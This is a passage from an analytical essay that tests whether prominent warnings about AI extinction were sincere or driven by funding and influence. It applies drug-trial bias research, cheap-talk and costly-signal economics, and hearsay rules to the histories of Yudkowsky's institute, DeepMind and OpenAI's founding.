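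Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders, to account for the possibility that companies simply pay for trials of better drugs. The drug company Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

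Oostrom found that most of this difference came from publication bias. Trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, while the trials themselves were similar in their patients, length and doses. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Much of the bias can therefore arise without anyone falsifying a result, and in this way it resembles the selection effect that donors may have had in AI safety.

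Personal payments seem to matter too. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reported on a study by Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and colleagues, who found that more than half of the lead investigators in drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Trials led by investigators with these ties were more likely to have positive results, even after the team accounted for who funded the trial. This is weaker evidence than Oostrom's, because a company may prefer to hire researchers who already think well of its drugs.

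In medicine, then, money noticeably biases results, but they still reflect the facts, so a listener should discount a sponsored trial without ignoring it. It would be rash to apply the same discount to extinction warnings, because their bias could easily be larger. A trial counts recoveries and other researchers can repeat it, whereas an extinction warning is a forecast of something that has never happened, which leaves more room for judgement.

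The comparison with drug companies is also awkward because they pay for good news about their products. The closest equivalent in AI is a lab's claim that its model is safe. A lab that warns its technology could kill everyone is more like a drug company that advertises a fatal side effect, and anyone who says the warning was made for gain needs to explain separately why it would help sales. The comparison works better for a non-profit institute whose funding depends on there being a catastrophe to study.

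### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false, and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much such talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener but wants something different. In their model, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and talk is more informative, in a sense they define, when the speaker's and listener's interests are more alike.

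*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), contains a simple version. Suppose a danger has a size between 0 and 1, with every size equally likely, and the listener wants a response of the same size. The expert knows the size but wants a response 0.1 larger. The expert can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener would expect it to be inflated, but can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The listener then responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the danger is 0.2, the expert wants a response of 0.3 and would do worse by saying "above", since 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. If the expert wants a response at least 0.25 too large, even this rough message isn't credible.

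This suggests that we should treat a precise probability of extinction from an interested speaker as a rough category, such as "serious" or "negligible". It also shows why a warning tells us nothing if the speaker wants as much alarm as possible, whatever the truth. But in another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who wants a sale, and doesn't care which of two goods the buyer takes, can credibly say which one is better. By the same logic, a lab that wanted only attention could still be believable about which of two dangers was worse, provided both would bring it equal attention.

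*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and statements that the listener can verify at the other. Most real warnings are not pure cheap talk. Extinction warnings fall somewhere in between, because nobody can verify the forecast itself but other researchers can check the reasoning and any experiments behind it. The forecaster's reputation is a weaker check than usual. People who make frequent forecasts have reason to be accurate, since others will remember their mistakes, but when someone forecasts extinction within some decades, the public can judge little of the forecast in the meantime, and nobody would be left to credit the forecaster if it came true.

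When words are uninformative, actions may be better evidence. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used education to show how an expensive action can reveal something that an observer can't see. Suppose some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, education raises a worker's pay by 1. Getting that much education would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive workers enrol. Employers can then tell who is more productive, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

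If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and that choice would reveal nothing. A sacrifice is therefore a costly signal of sincerity only if an insincere person would lose more by it than they gained. Resigning from a well-paid job may qualify, because a person who really fears the technology gets a clear conscience in return and a cynic does not. Resigning and moving straight to a better job doesn't qualify, since a cynic would do that too. Spence also points out that people need not think of themselves as signalling, so a resignation can be informative even if the person wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

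American courts rely on a similar idea. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a "statement against interest" if the person who made it is unavailable to testify. The statement must be so damaging to the person's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they "believed it to be true". A report on evidence rules by the New Jersey Courts quotes the federal drafters' assumption that people do not make damaging statements "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". That assumption goes further than the rule's wording, which refers only to belief. Someone's willingness to make a damaging statement is good evidence that they believe it, but they could still be wrong, especially about the future.

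### Five tests

These ideas lead to five tests of motive. Each compares what we would expect from a sincere speaker with what we would expect from someone seeking money or influence.

| Test | Sincerity predicts | Gain-seeking predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the warning come before the reward? | The person warned when there was nothing to gain | The warning began once a reward was in sight |
| Did the funder want it? | The message is the same under funders with different wishes | The message follows the wishes of whoever is paying |
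| Do private words match public ones? | The person expresses the same fear in private | In private, the person doubts the danger or treats it as a sales pitch |
| What did it cost? | The person sometimes accepts a real loss | The person makes only sacrifices that pay off |
| Did it change when incentives changed? | The message changes with the evidence | The message changes with the rewards |

Courts use a similar test to asking whether the warning came before the reward. If a lawyer accuses a witness of inventing a story because of a recent motive, the other side may answer with the witness's earlier statements that match the testimony. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that these statements must date from before the alleged motive arose. It called such a statement "a square rebuttal" of the charge that the motive produced the testimony.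 The lower court had been less strict, reasoning that people with a motive to lie do not always lie. The Supreme Court accepted that later statements may also have some value, but thought they answered the accusation less directly.

The Court conceded that a motive can be hard to date, and this difficulty is the test's greatest weakness when applied to AI. Altman warned of extinction months before he helped to found OpenAI, so whether his warning came before the motive depends on when he began to think about a company. An early warning may also have been made for gain even if the writer had no product to sell, since he may have wanted donations or followers. An early date does not explain why someone repeats the warning more loudly 20 years later, either. The test is therefore most useful against the adoption version of the charge and least useful against the timing version.

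Critics also have to show that the reward came from the warning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. They found no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then made people worry more. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from an interested source. Its explanation is simple and plausible, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that the warnings had no effect on investors.

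Asking whether the funder wanted the warning is most useful when a speaker's funding changes. A researcher who gives the same warning while working for a company that dislikes it, and later for a charity that welcomes it, is probably sincere. The question can't establish sincerity if the researcher has only ever had sympathetic funders. A donor who fears AI will look for people who already share that fear, so their warnings will match the donor's wishes whether or not they are sincere. Letters and grant applications would help if they showed a funder asking for a stronger warning, or a researcher changing a conclusion to please a funder. Rejected proposals would be just as useful for detecting whether donors chose people who already agreed with them, for the same reason that Oostrom needed the unpublished trials.

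Private statements can be very strong evidence, but mainly that a warning was insincere. If an executive had told a friend that talk of extinction was nonsense and good for sales, that would nearly prove the critics' case. A private expression of fear proves less, because the speaker may want to impress the listener. Founders talk privately to investors and possible recruits, so an email about extinction could be sincere, a sales pitch or both. Musk's remark to the sceptics at Zuckerberg's dinner is better evidence than most, and remarks to a spouse or in a diary would be better still. Private documents are also weaker evidence once people in the industry expect courts or journalists to read them.

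Judging a warning by what the person gave up means also considering what they already had and what they received afterwards. A billionaire's donation may be large and still not affect how the donor lives, and a scientist close to retirement gives up less salary by resigning than one at the start of a career. Attention and a new job may make up for part of the loss. A large, unrewarded sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but the lack of one is poor evidence against it, because someone who fears AI may sincerely believe they can do more good by staying inside a lab. Someone who only wanted to keep the salary would give the same explanation, so the explanation doesn't help to tell the two apart.

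The last test is whether the message changes when the rewards do. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Altman left out extinction when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, although he had written about it in 2015. That would fit a company head who tells each audience what suits him. But it is evidence that he played the danger down when it was inconvenient, which is not what critics usually accuse him of. It also leaves open whether he believed what he wrote in 2015.

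The test works badly when evidence and incentives change together, as they did after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT gave people a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it also made AI far more lucrative and warnings about it far more newsworthy. A person who first spoke of extinction in the spring of 2023 could have been responding to either the evidence or the incentives. It is more informative to look at people whose incentives conflicted with the evidence, such as employees who became more worried as their company shares became more valuable.

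## Did the first donors and investors want warnings of extinction?

Before 2014 there was no AI boom to profit from, and so few people funded work on superintelligence that we can consider each of them individually. If the warnings in those years were made to attract money, at least some of these funders should have been willing to pay for talk of extinction. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel, who supported it from 2005, wanted to get superintelligence sooner. Tallinn came to the institute because it had frightened him. Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis had talked to him about the danger, which makes DeepMind the strongest evidence against the view that the early warnings had nothing to do with money.

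### Yudkowsky's first donor

In 1999 Yudkowsky, who turned 20 that September, wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He ran a mailing list for people who hoped to create an intelligence greater than ours (the Singularity) "as fast as possible", in the words of the notice *LIST: Singularitarians*. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he posted to several lists on New Year's Day 2000, he proposed to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

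The plan already included a warning of extinction, but from nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). Yudkowsky thought that a war fought with nanotechnology could destroy humanity, and that a superintelligence was the best hope of preventing this. He could therefore appeal urgently to donors before he saw any danger in AI, and he was asking them to fund AI as the remedy.

He had thought hard about what funders and the public wanted to hear, and he expected alarm to lose him support. He hoped the cause would catch on among "Silicon Valley millionaires", and guessed that between $100,000 and $1 million would pay for one or two projects. He rejected venture capital because a start-up would take too long and no investor was likely to accept that profit was only "a pleasant side-effect" of ending the human condition. Foundations were a possibility, but he noticed that each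 would pay only for what it liked. Software that taught children mathematics would have suited many more of them, and he was prepared to turn the project in that direction as a last resort. He also considered whether talk of the Singularity might panic people, and thought introductory material could perhaps tone it down. If politicians tried to regulate AI, he wanted to fight the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China.

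The Atkinses and Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name. Brian Atkins provided the first money. Within about eight months, Yudkowsky had decided that superintelligence could be catastrophic.

He explained how this happened in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a September 2008 blog post now on LessWrong, the forum he founded the following year. In 2000 he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right, better than people could, and do it. He reasoned that if life turned out to be meaningless, nothing was right, and it did not matter what the machine did. But it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to die even if life was meaningless. Under his theory, respecting their wishes would not be especially right in a meaningless world. He was not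 satisfied with this answer, partly because he was a perfectionist and partly because it gave those people a reason to oppose his project and support a different one.

Yudkowsky justified spending time on the problem with thoughts like "What about Brian Atkins?" Atkins was funding the institute and presumably wanted to live. Yudkowsky felt that people who help out of generosity should not come to regret it, and that he owed it to Atkins to be doing what Atkins thought he was doing. He therefore began to design a fallback, a morality that programmers could write into the machine in case it did not discover one for itself. This forced him to think about the details for the first time, and he found the problem much harder than he had assumed. He told the journalist Keach Hagey much the same story for her 2025 biography of Altman.

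Documents from the time support the outline. Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) on 18 April 2001, almost nine months after the institute was founded. In it he asked whether an AI with human-level or greater intelligence would be helpful or hostile, and described how to design a benevolent one. That same month the institute began to accept tax-deductible donations. Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to others in the field. The people most likely to give were enthusiasts like those on his mailing list, who wanted the Singularity soon and had not asked anyone to worry about it, so the timing is weak evidence that he raised the danger to attract donations.

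The only evidence for the part about Atkins is Yudkowsky's own account. He told the same story twice, 17 years apart, but he could have misremembered it in 2008 and repeated the mistake. He also had some reason to tell it, since the institute still depended on donations in 2008 and the story makes him look like someone who cares about his donors' interests. But it also makes his younger self look foolish, and he insisted in the same post that his reasons for looking into the problem "don't matter at all" compared with the fact that he did so.

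The eight-month figure is also too simple. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another 2008 post, Yudkowsky dated his full change of mind to late 2002. Until then he had treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute could afford it. He finally accepted that he did not know how to build a safe AI and had to stop. He wrote that this was very hard to admit to people who were interested only in working code, or at least in someone ready to write it, and that anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost standing.

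The claim that honesty lowered Yudkowsky's status is his own, but a comment under the post supports it. The commenter called his approach "batty as hell" and ridiculed the idea that only self-restraint kept him from writing a program that could destroy the world. The commenter also argued, more fairly, that someone who never produces anything testable can never be publicly proved wrong. Yudkowsky's position did have that advantage, which would have suited someone who wanted to live on donations indefinitely.

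In Yudkowsky's account, Atkins had paid for a faster superintelligence and never asked for a warning, so the account doesn't show that Yudkowsky changed his mind to please a donor. If it is right, Atkins did influence the message, but through Yudkowsky's sense of obligation and in a direction Atkins had not requested. A cynic could reply that Friendly AI gave the institute a speciality that no other AI project had, and so gave donors a reason to choose it. But Yudkowsky would have had to foresee in 2001 that fear of AI would attract donors, when there was hardly any sign that it would, and he could already use nanotechnology to frighten people.

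Commercial investors were no more promising an audience for warnings of extinction. In December 2004, in the mailing-list post *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky criticised Justin Corwin, who was looking for a way to explain the likely returns on AI research to investors. Yudkowsky wrote that venture capitalists would never ask about the survival of humanity, and that anyone who spent long enough trying to persuade them would end up thinking mainly about whether AI could make money and would "lose track of the one most important thing". He was complaining that raising money makes people forget about extinction, which is the reverse of the charge that they warned of it to attract investors. He worked for a charity and had some reason to look down on venture capital, but Corwin seems to have had the same impression of investors, because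 he had set safety concerns aside as unhelpful for this kind of planning.

### What Thiel thought he was paying for

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, began supporting the institute a year later. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and in February he joined its board of advisers. That May the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, an annual gathering of scientists, entrepreneurs and enthusiasts that ran until 2012. Thiel, and later his foundation, remained important funders until 2015.

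Thiel has since said that he misunderstood what he was funding. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of his talk at the Oxford Union. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people thought of AI in a "generally positive utopian" way. They knew it was somewhat dangerous and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but they wanted to go faster. He remembered the institute as promoting "accelerationist utopian technology". When he got back in touch with people there by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he felt that it had become an "escapist Burning Man camp" and gone "from transhumanism to Luddite".

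We can check some of this against the purposes that the institute declared on its tax forms, which Timelines records.

| Years | Declared purpose | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The Atkinses' funding, Thiel's first gift and the first Summit |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and foster research on it | The institute gives a grant to start OpenCog, a project to build AGI |
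| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve the odds of "humanity surviving future technological advances" | The institute plays down OpenCog, and Tallinn begins to give |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and build one only "as necessary" | The institute turns to mathematical research, and Thiel's support ends |

Thiel is right about how the institute's aims changed. It set out to build an AI, and in 2007 it appointed as director of research Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who led its work on OpenCog. It added survival to its stated purpose only in 2010, the year Goertzel stepped down, and by 2013 it was describing building an AI as something it would do if it had to. An investor who had given money to get an AI built had reason to feel that he was now paying for something else.

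But Thiel makes the early institute sound more carefree than it was. In December 2004, a year before Thiel's first gift, Yudkowsky wrote in a post that humanity was possibly in imminent danger of extinction, and joked that AI would probably turn the solar system into paperclips. By October 2010 Ben Goertzel was publicly attacking what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", which he said went "way beyond" the claim that AGI might be an existential risk. Thiel continued his support for about five more years. He may have disliked the idea less than he now remembers, or, as his talk of getting back in touch suggests, he may not have been paying attention.

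Thiel's best evidence for the change came too late to have influenced him. At Oxford he read out a post from April 2022 in which Yudkowsky gave up on solving the problem and proposed that humanity should at least "die with slightly more dignity". Thiel said that this confirmed his suspicion, but by then he had not been an important donor for seven years. He was also speaking as a critic of the movement, and he has attacked Yudkowsky several times since. Someone in his position would naturally rather have been misled about a utopian project than have paid for a decade of what he now regards as scaremongering.

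Even with these doubts, the Thiel years are poor evidence that the warnings were made to please funders. The institute became gloomier while one of its main donors wanted progress, and if his account is true, it eventually lost him because of that gloom. We should not make too much of this sacrifice, because there is no sign that anyone at the institute knew in advance that it would lose him, and by 2015 other donors who did fear AI were beginning to appear.

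### Tallinn, and a charity evaluator that said no

Tallinn, a programmer who had made his money from Skype, was one of the first of these donors. In December 2010 he and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile app company, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the institute. The appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, first addressed people interested in "optimal philanthropy", then described how greatly an intelligence explosion could transform the world.

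Five months later he explained his reasons to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that advises donors on where their money will do most good. They published an edited record of the call and the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is just trying to stay alive. He argued that if a machine were as far above us as we are above insects, it was hard to imagine the world not changing completely. He therefore thought it was up to the doubters to show that the institute's work was useless.

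The institute had alarmed Tallinn before he supported it, so his money cannot have caused its alarm. Nor was he especially keen to fund more warnings. Asked whether the institute should raise awareness or develop tools for making AI safe, he said that tools were clearly more valuable and that it seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing. The emails are better evidence of sincerity than the call, because both men edited the transcript of the call for publication. Karnofsky suggested that an AI might only answer questions, as Google Maps gives directions without driving the car, and would therefore be much less dangerous. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered one version of this idea, thanked him and came back the next day with three possible cases, which he would hardly have done if his concern were insincere.

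Tallinn's gift does give critics some support. A warning had now brought in a rich donor, and from then on anyone at the institute could see that warnings might bring in more. But fear was not the only thing that attracted donors. Timelines notes that several of the larger ones first encountered the institute through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which he began to publish in 2010. Still, whether a warning came before the reward is easier to judge for the years before Tallinn's gift than for those after it.

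A third person on the call, Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was sceptical. Tallinn had compared the task to defusing a bomb, and Amodei worried that the comparison was "completely off". There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, in which case trying to defuse it could set it off. Amodei was doubtful in 2011, when he had no AI company and nothing to gain from warnings, and he became a prominent warner after he had founded a lab. We would expect this pattern if self-interest motivated his warnings, but also if he had thought the theory of 2011 too vague and then watched AI improve for a decade. His objection at the time was mostly about vagueness.

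GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. On the call, Karnofsky complained that its staff had few technical achievements. He had also argued to them that they should be producing something commercially useful as they worked, such as speech recognition or translation software, both to make a profit and to test their insights. Tallinn disagreed, arguing that nobody demands that a cure for a fatal disease have other uses.

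In May 2012, after repeated requests from readers, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. GiveWell shared much of its concern but wanted evidence of competence, which louder warnings would not have supplied. If the institute had been shaping its message to win over GiveWell, it would have talked less about extinction and tried to show its competence, for example by selling software.

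### DeepMind's founders and their investors

All these people were funding a charity. DeepMind was a company that intended to build AGI, and its founders themselves talked to investors about the danger.

Legg did not adopt his fear of AI to sell shares. He had already expressed it in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, two years before he and Hassabis started DeepMind. He argued that a superintelligent machine would have something close to absolute power, and that people should prepare in advance if they wanted to avert disaster and enjoy the benefits. A thesis was unlikely to attract venture capital, and Legg's memories of those years suggest that talk of AGI was more likely to harm an academic career than to help it.

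A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg, objected to Yudkowsky's plan to make AI safe in theory before building it. He wrote that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so anyone who solved safety before building AGI was unlikely to build it first. If this was Legg, by 2008 he held both beliefs that DeepMind would later take to investors, that AGI was dangerous and that it made sense to get on with building it. Acting on the second belief required a great deal of capital. His fear may well have been disinterested, but his conclusion happened to justify the company he went on to found.

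Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Summit of August 2010. Hassabis has often said that he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess while everyone else was pitching a company. When the two founders later pitched investors, they said that they meant to build AGI and that it might be dangerous. Thiel invested $2.25 million.

One interpretation is that the founders were being candid. Legg had already published his fears, so an investor who looked him up would have found them. By Yudkowsky's account, venture capitalists did not ask about human survival, so the founders were volunteering a serious drawback they could have left out. Thiel was backing AI because he wanted more of it. A pitch designed only to please him would have focused on progress and not mentioned disaster, and he later claimed to have walked away from the institute when disaster was all it talked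 about.

The other explanation is that the danger made the company look important. Most researchers still dismissed AGI, so DeepMind's hardest task was to convince investors that it might succeed. A founder who worries about what will happen if the plan works makes the plan sound more likely to work. Thiel was also unusual among investors because he had spent five years funding an institute that took superintelligence seriously. He would have been receptive to founders who did the same, and he may have seen some concern about safety as a sign that they had thought the matter through. He remembered enthusiasts in the early 2000s who knew that AI was dangerous and wanted it anyway, and Hassabis and Legg were offering him much the same outlook.

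I think Legg was more likely being candid, because he had said the same thing when he had no investors. But he could have been sincere and still noticed which parts of his story held a billionaire's interest, so he may have chosen when to give his warnings with investors in mind. It would help to know whether the founders spoke as openly to investors with no connection to the Singularity Summits, and whether any of those investors turned them down because of what they said.

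Musk's investment is better evidence for the critics, because the danger does seem to have prompted it. Hao (2025), in an excerpt from the book *Empire of AI*, describes Hassabis visiting Musk at the SpaceX rocket factory in or shortly after 2012. Hassabis told him that an AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity. Musk had been counting on a Mars colony as a refuge, and Hassabis remarked with amusement that a superintelligence would follow people into the galaxy. Musk was less amused and invested $5 million in DeepMind "to keep tabs on the company".

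Maureen Dowd told the story differently in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. In her version, Musk called the settlement of other planets the most important project in the world, Hassabis replied that his own project was more important, and Musk then brought up the danger of AI as a reason to go to Mars. If Hassabis raised the danger, he may have been using it to impress a possible investor. If Musk did, Hassabis was boasting about his company and merely had a quick answer about Mars. Hagey dates the meeting to 2013. Writers had to reconstruct the private conversation years later, when Musk had already helped to found a competitor to DeepMind and had good reason to present himself as having foreseen the danger.

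Musk explained his investment closer to the event. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he put money into AI companies to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out to be dangerous, not to make a return. He seems to have invested because he was worried, whereas critics usually suppose that danger attracts investors by making the product look powerful. The difference hardly mattered to Hassabis, who had the same $5 million to hire engineers either way, and he could have learned from the episode that fear helps raise money.

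Hassabis is less likely to have gone to the factory already knowing this. Musk was not yet famous for his views on AI, and telling him that his life's work offered no protection would have been a risky way to win him over. Hassabis also appears to have given much the same account of AI to Thiel, who wanted it sooner, as to Musk, who came to dread it. We would expect this if he believed what he was saying.

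The largest sum came from Google, which bought DeepMind in January 2014 for several hundred million dollars. Google's co-founder Larry Page had argued with Musk about AI at Musk's birthday party the year before. According to Hao, Page did not mind if machines surpassed people, called this the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of being a "specist" for objecting. DeepMind's fears of extinction cannot have attracted someone with those views, although the account of the quarrel probably comes in large part from Musk. DeepMind's pitch documents from 2010 to 2013 would be better evidence of what its founders said than anyone's memory.

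## Did OpenAI's founders speak of extinction to win money and staff?

In February 2014 Sam Altman, an investor in start-ups, wrote excitedly about AI and did not mention extinction. A year later he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Three months later he proposed a new AI lab to Elon Musk, who already feared the technology and became the lab's largest early donor. This episode fits the charge that the warnings had an ulterior motive better than any other. It is also among the best documented, because Musk later sued Altman and the lawsuit made many of their private emails public.

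### Altman's two blog posts

Altman wrote the 2014 post *AI* after a friend asked him at lunch which technology trend he was probably ignoring. He thought that AI, like any new technology, would probably not work, but that AGI might, and that if it did, it would be "the biggest development in technology ever". Computer science professors mentioned AI with a smirk, and he found them too pessimistic. He was most puzzled by whether a program could ever decide for itself what it wanted. He wrote that people might not want to build such a machine, but he sounded more curious than worried. In the best outcome he could imagine, computers would do things and humans would think.

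Altman began *Machine intelligence*, a two-part post, on 25 February 2015. In it he wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to happen than a hostile superintelligence, but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them. Most goals could make use of resources that humans are using, and a machine might remove us as we wash bacteria off our hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He would not guess whether the danger was ten or a hundred years away, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to ignore it because it was far off.

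In the second part he asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted a new American agency to monitor companies' progress, and suggested that beyond some point developers should have to work on computers cut off from all networks and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. He also wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible, to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and to provide plenty of research money to groups that complied. He was about to start a lab himself, and could expect it to be counted among the good guys.

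Google's purchase of DeepMind explains little of the change in Altman's tone, because the press reported it in January 2014 and his cheerful post already referred to "recently acquired" companies. Bostrom's book came out that July, and Musk began to warn the public in August. Altman recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and his argument about indifferent machines and resources is essentially Bostrom's. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including "especially" Amodei, Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, but he did not mention Musk.

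The obvious explanation is that Altman read the book, talked to people who had thought about the problem and changed his mind. But by early 2015 the fear of AI had become respectable among some of the richest people in Silicon Valley, and an ambitious investor might have voiced it to win their favour. The dates fit both explanations. What Altman wrote fits the first somewhat better, since he made a specific argument and showed it to readers who could catch mistakes. He also expected scorn. Shortly afterwards, in *Technology predictions*, he listed famous misjudgements, such as an adviser's verdict in 1956 that space travel was "utter bilge". The last was the view that superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous, which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

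Scorn does not necessarily deter investors, though. Altman advised founders on the same blog that the best start-up ideas seem bad but are good. Shin (2023) quotes him as saying, at least partly in jest, that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Fear of AI and commercial interest in it seem to have been compatible.

### Did Altman mirror Musk?

Musk's *Complaint* (2024), filed in a California court that February, alleges that Altman "purported to share" Musk's concerns about AGI. His second *Complaint* (2024), filed in a federal court in August, goes much further. It alleges that Altman "feigned altruism" to obtain free start-up capital, began by "testing the waters", and used the non-profit as the hook for a "long con". The difference may be partly legal. In February Musk was suing mainly for breach of contract, which someone can commit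 even if he meant to keep the contract when he made it, whereas in August he was suing for fraud, which required Altman to have been dishonest from the start.

Hao summarises the allegation in Musk's lawsuit by writing that it was as if Altman had mirrored everything Musk had ever said on the subject to win his trust. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she gives her own explanation, which is about the organisation as a whole. She says Altman was late to the field and could not match Google's money, so he chose a non-profit with a compelling mission to attract researchers and goodwill. As evidence of how he thought, she cites a 2013 blog post in which he quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company. In an interview with Big Think, she said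 that both Altman and Musk "already had an egotistical motive" when they founded OpenAI.

In October 2024, OpenAI's lawyers rejected the fraud claims, writing that Musk had "larded" his complaint with allegations he could not support (Fortune, 2024). According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman told jurors in 2026 that he found it hard to grasp the idea that he had tried to "steal a charity", and said that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money. Both replies address what OpenAI promised and later did, not whether Altman believed what he wrote in February 2015.

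The order of events fits poorly with Musk's version. His lawyers say Altman first approached him in March 2015 (early in the month in one complaint, later in the other), asking for help with an open letter to the government. Altman had already published the warning on his blog by then. If he wrote it to influence Musk, he did so before he had asked him for anything.

One of the happier possibilities in Altman's posts was that we might make superhuman machine intelligence "a descendent of humanity". Musk had quarrelled with Page over much the same idea. Altman may not have known about the quarrel, but someone carefully copying Musk's opinions would be unlikely to have presented this idea as a good outcome.

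Altman could also have picked up Musk's opinions about AI because he admired him, as people often do, without planning to profit from it. According to Hao, Altman often called Musk a childhood hero, and on a tour of the SpaceX factory he was deeply impressed by Musk's certainty about sending rockets to Mars. Altman could also have believed in the danger and still talked about it more when Musk was listening.

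### The proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence. Since AI was coming anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm where he was president. He proposed that some kind of non-profit hold the technology for the world and that the staff get "startup-like compensation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

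If Altman was sincere, the email follows naturally from his blog post, in which he said that people should fight the danger but might not survive it. His asking how to stop AI also suggests that he thought it harmful. If he wanted backing, the email was well suited to a man who feared both AI and Google. Although the email was private, it is weak evidence of what Altman believed, because he sent it to a possible donor who already held the view it expressed.

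He also gave no reason to think that a second lab would make the first one safer, when it might make both hurry. Someone concerned mainly about extinction should have worried about this, but founders who sincerely fear extinction can overlook such a problem when solving it would mean not starting the lab.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a detailed plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. Someone who raised safety only to win money and staff would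 have had little reason to propose it. But the other four governors were billionaires whose names would attract both, and Altman told Musk that his public support would be "really helpful for recruiting" even if he gave the lab little of his time.

The same email contains the best evidence that Altman timed what he said. He and Musk had been preparing the letter calling on the government to regulate AI. Altman now thought it best to wait until the lab was under way, and then release the letter with a message like "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a ..." about the constraints the world needs. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Altman had already published a list of such constraints in March, when he also wrote that people should agree on a regulatory strategy "quickly".

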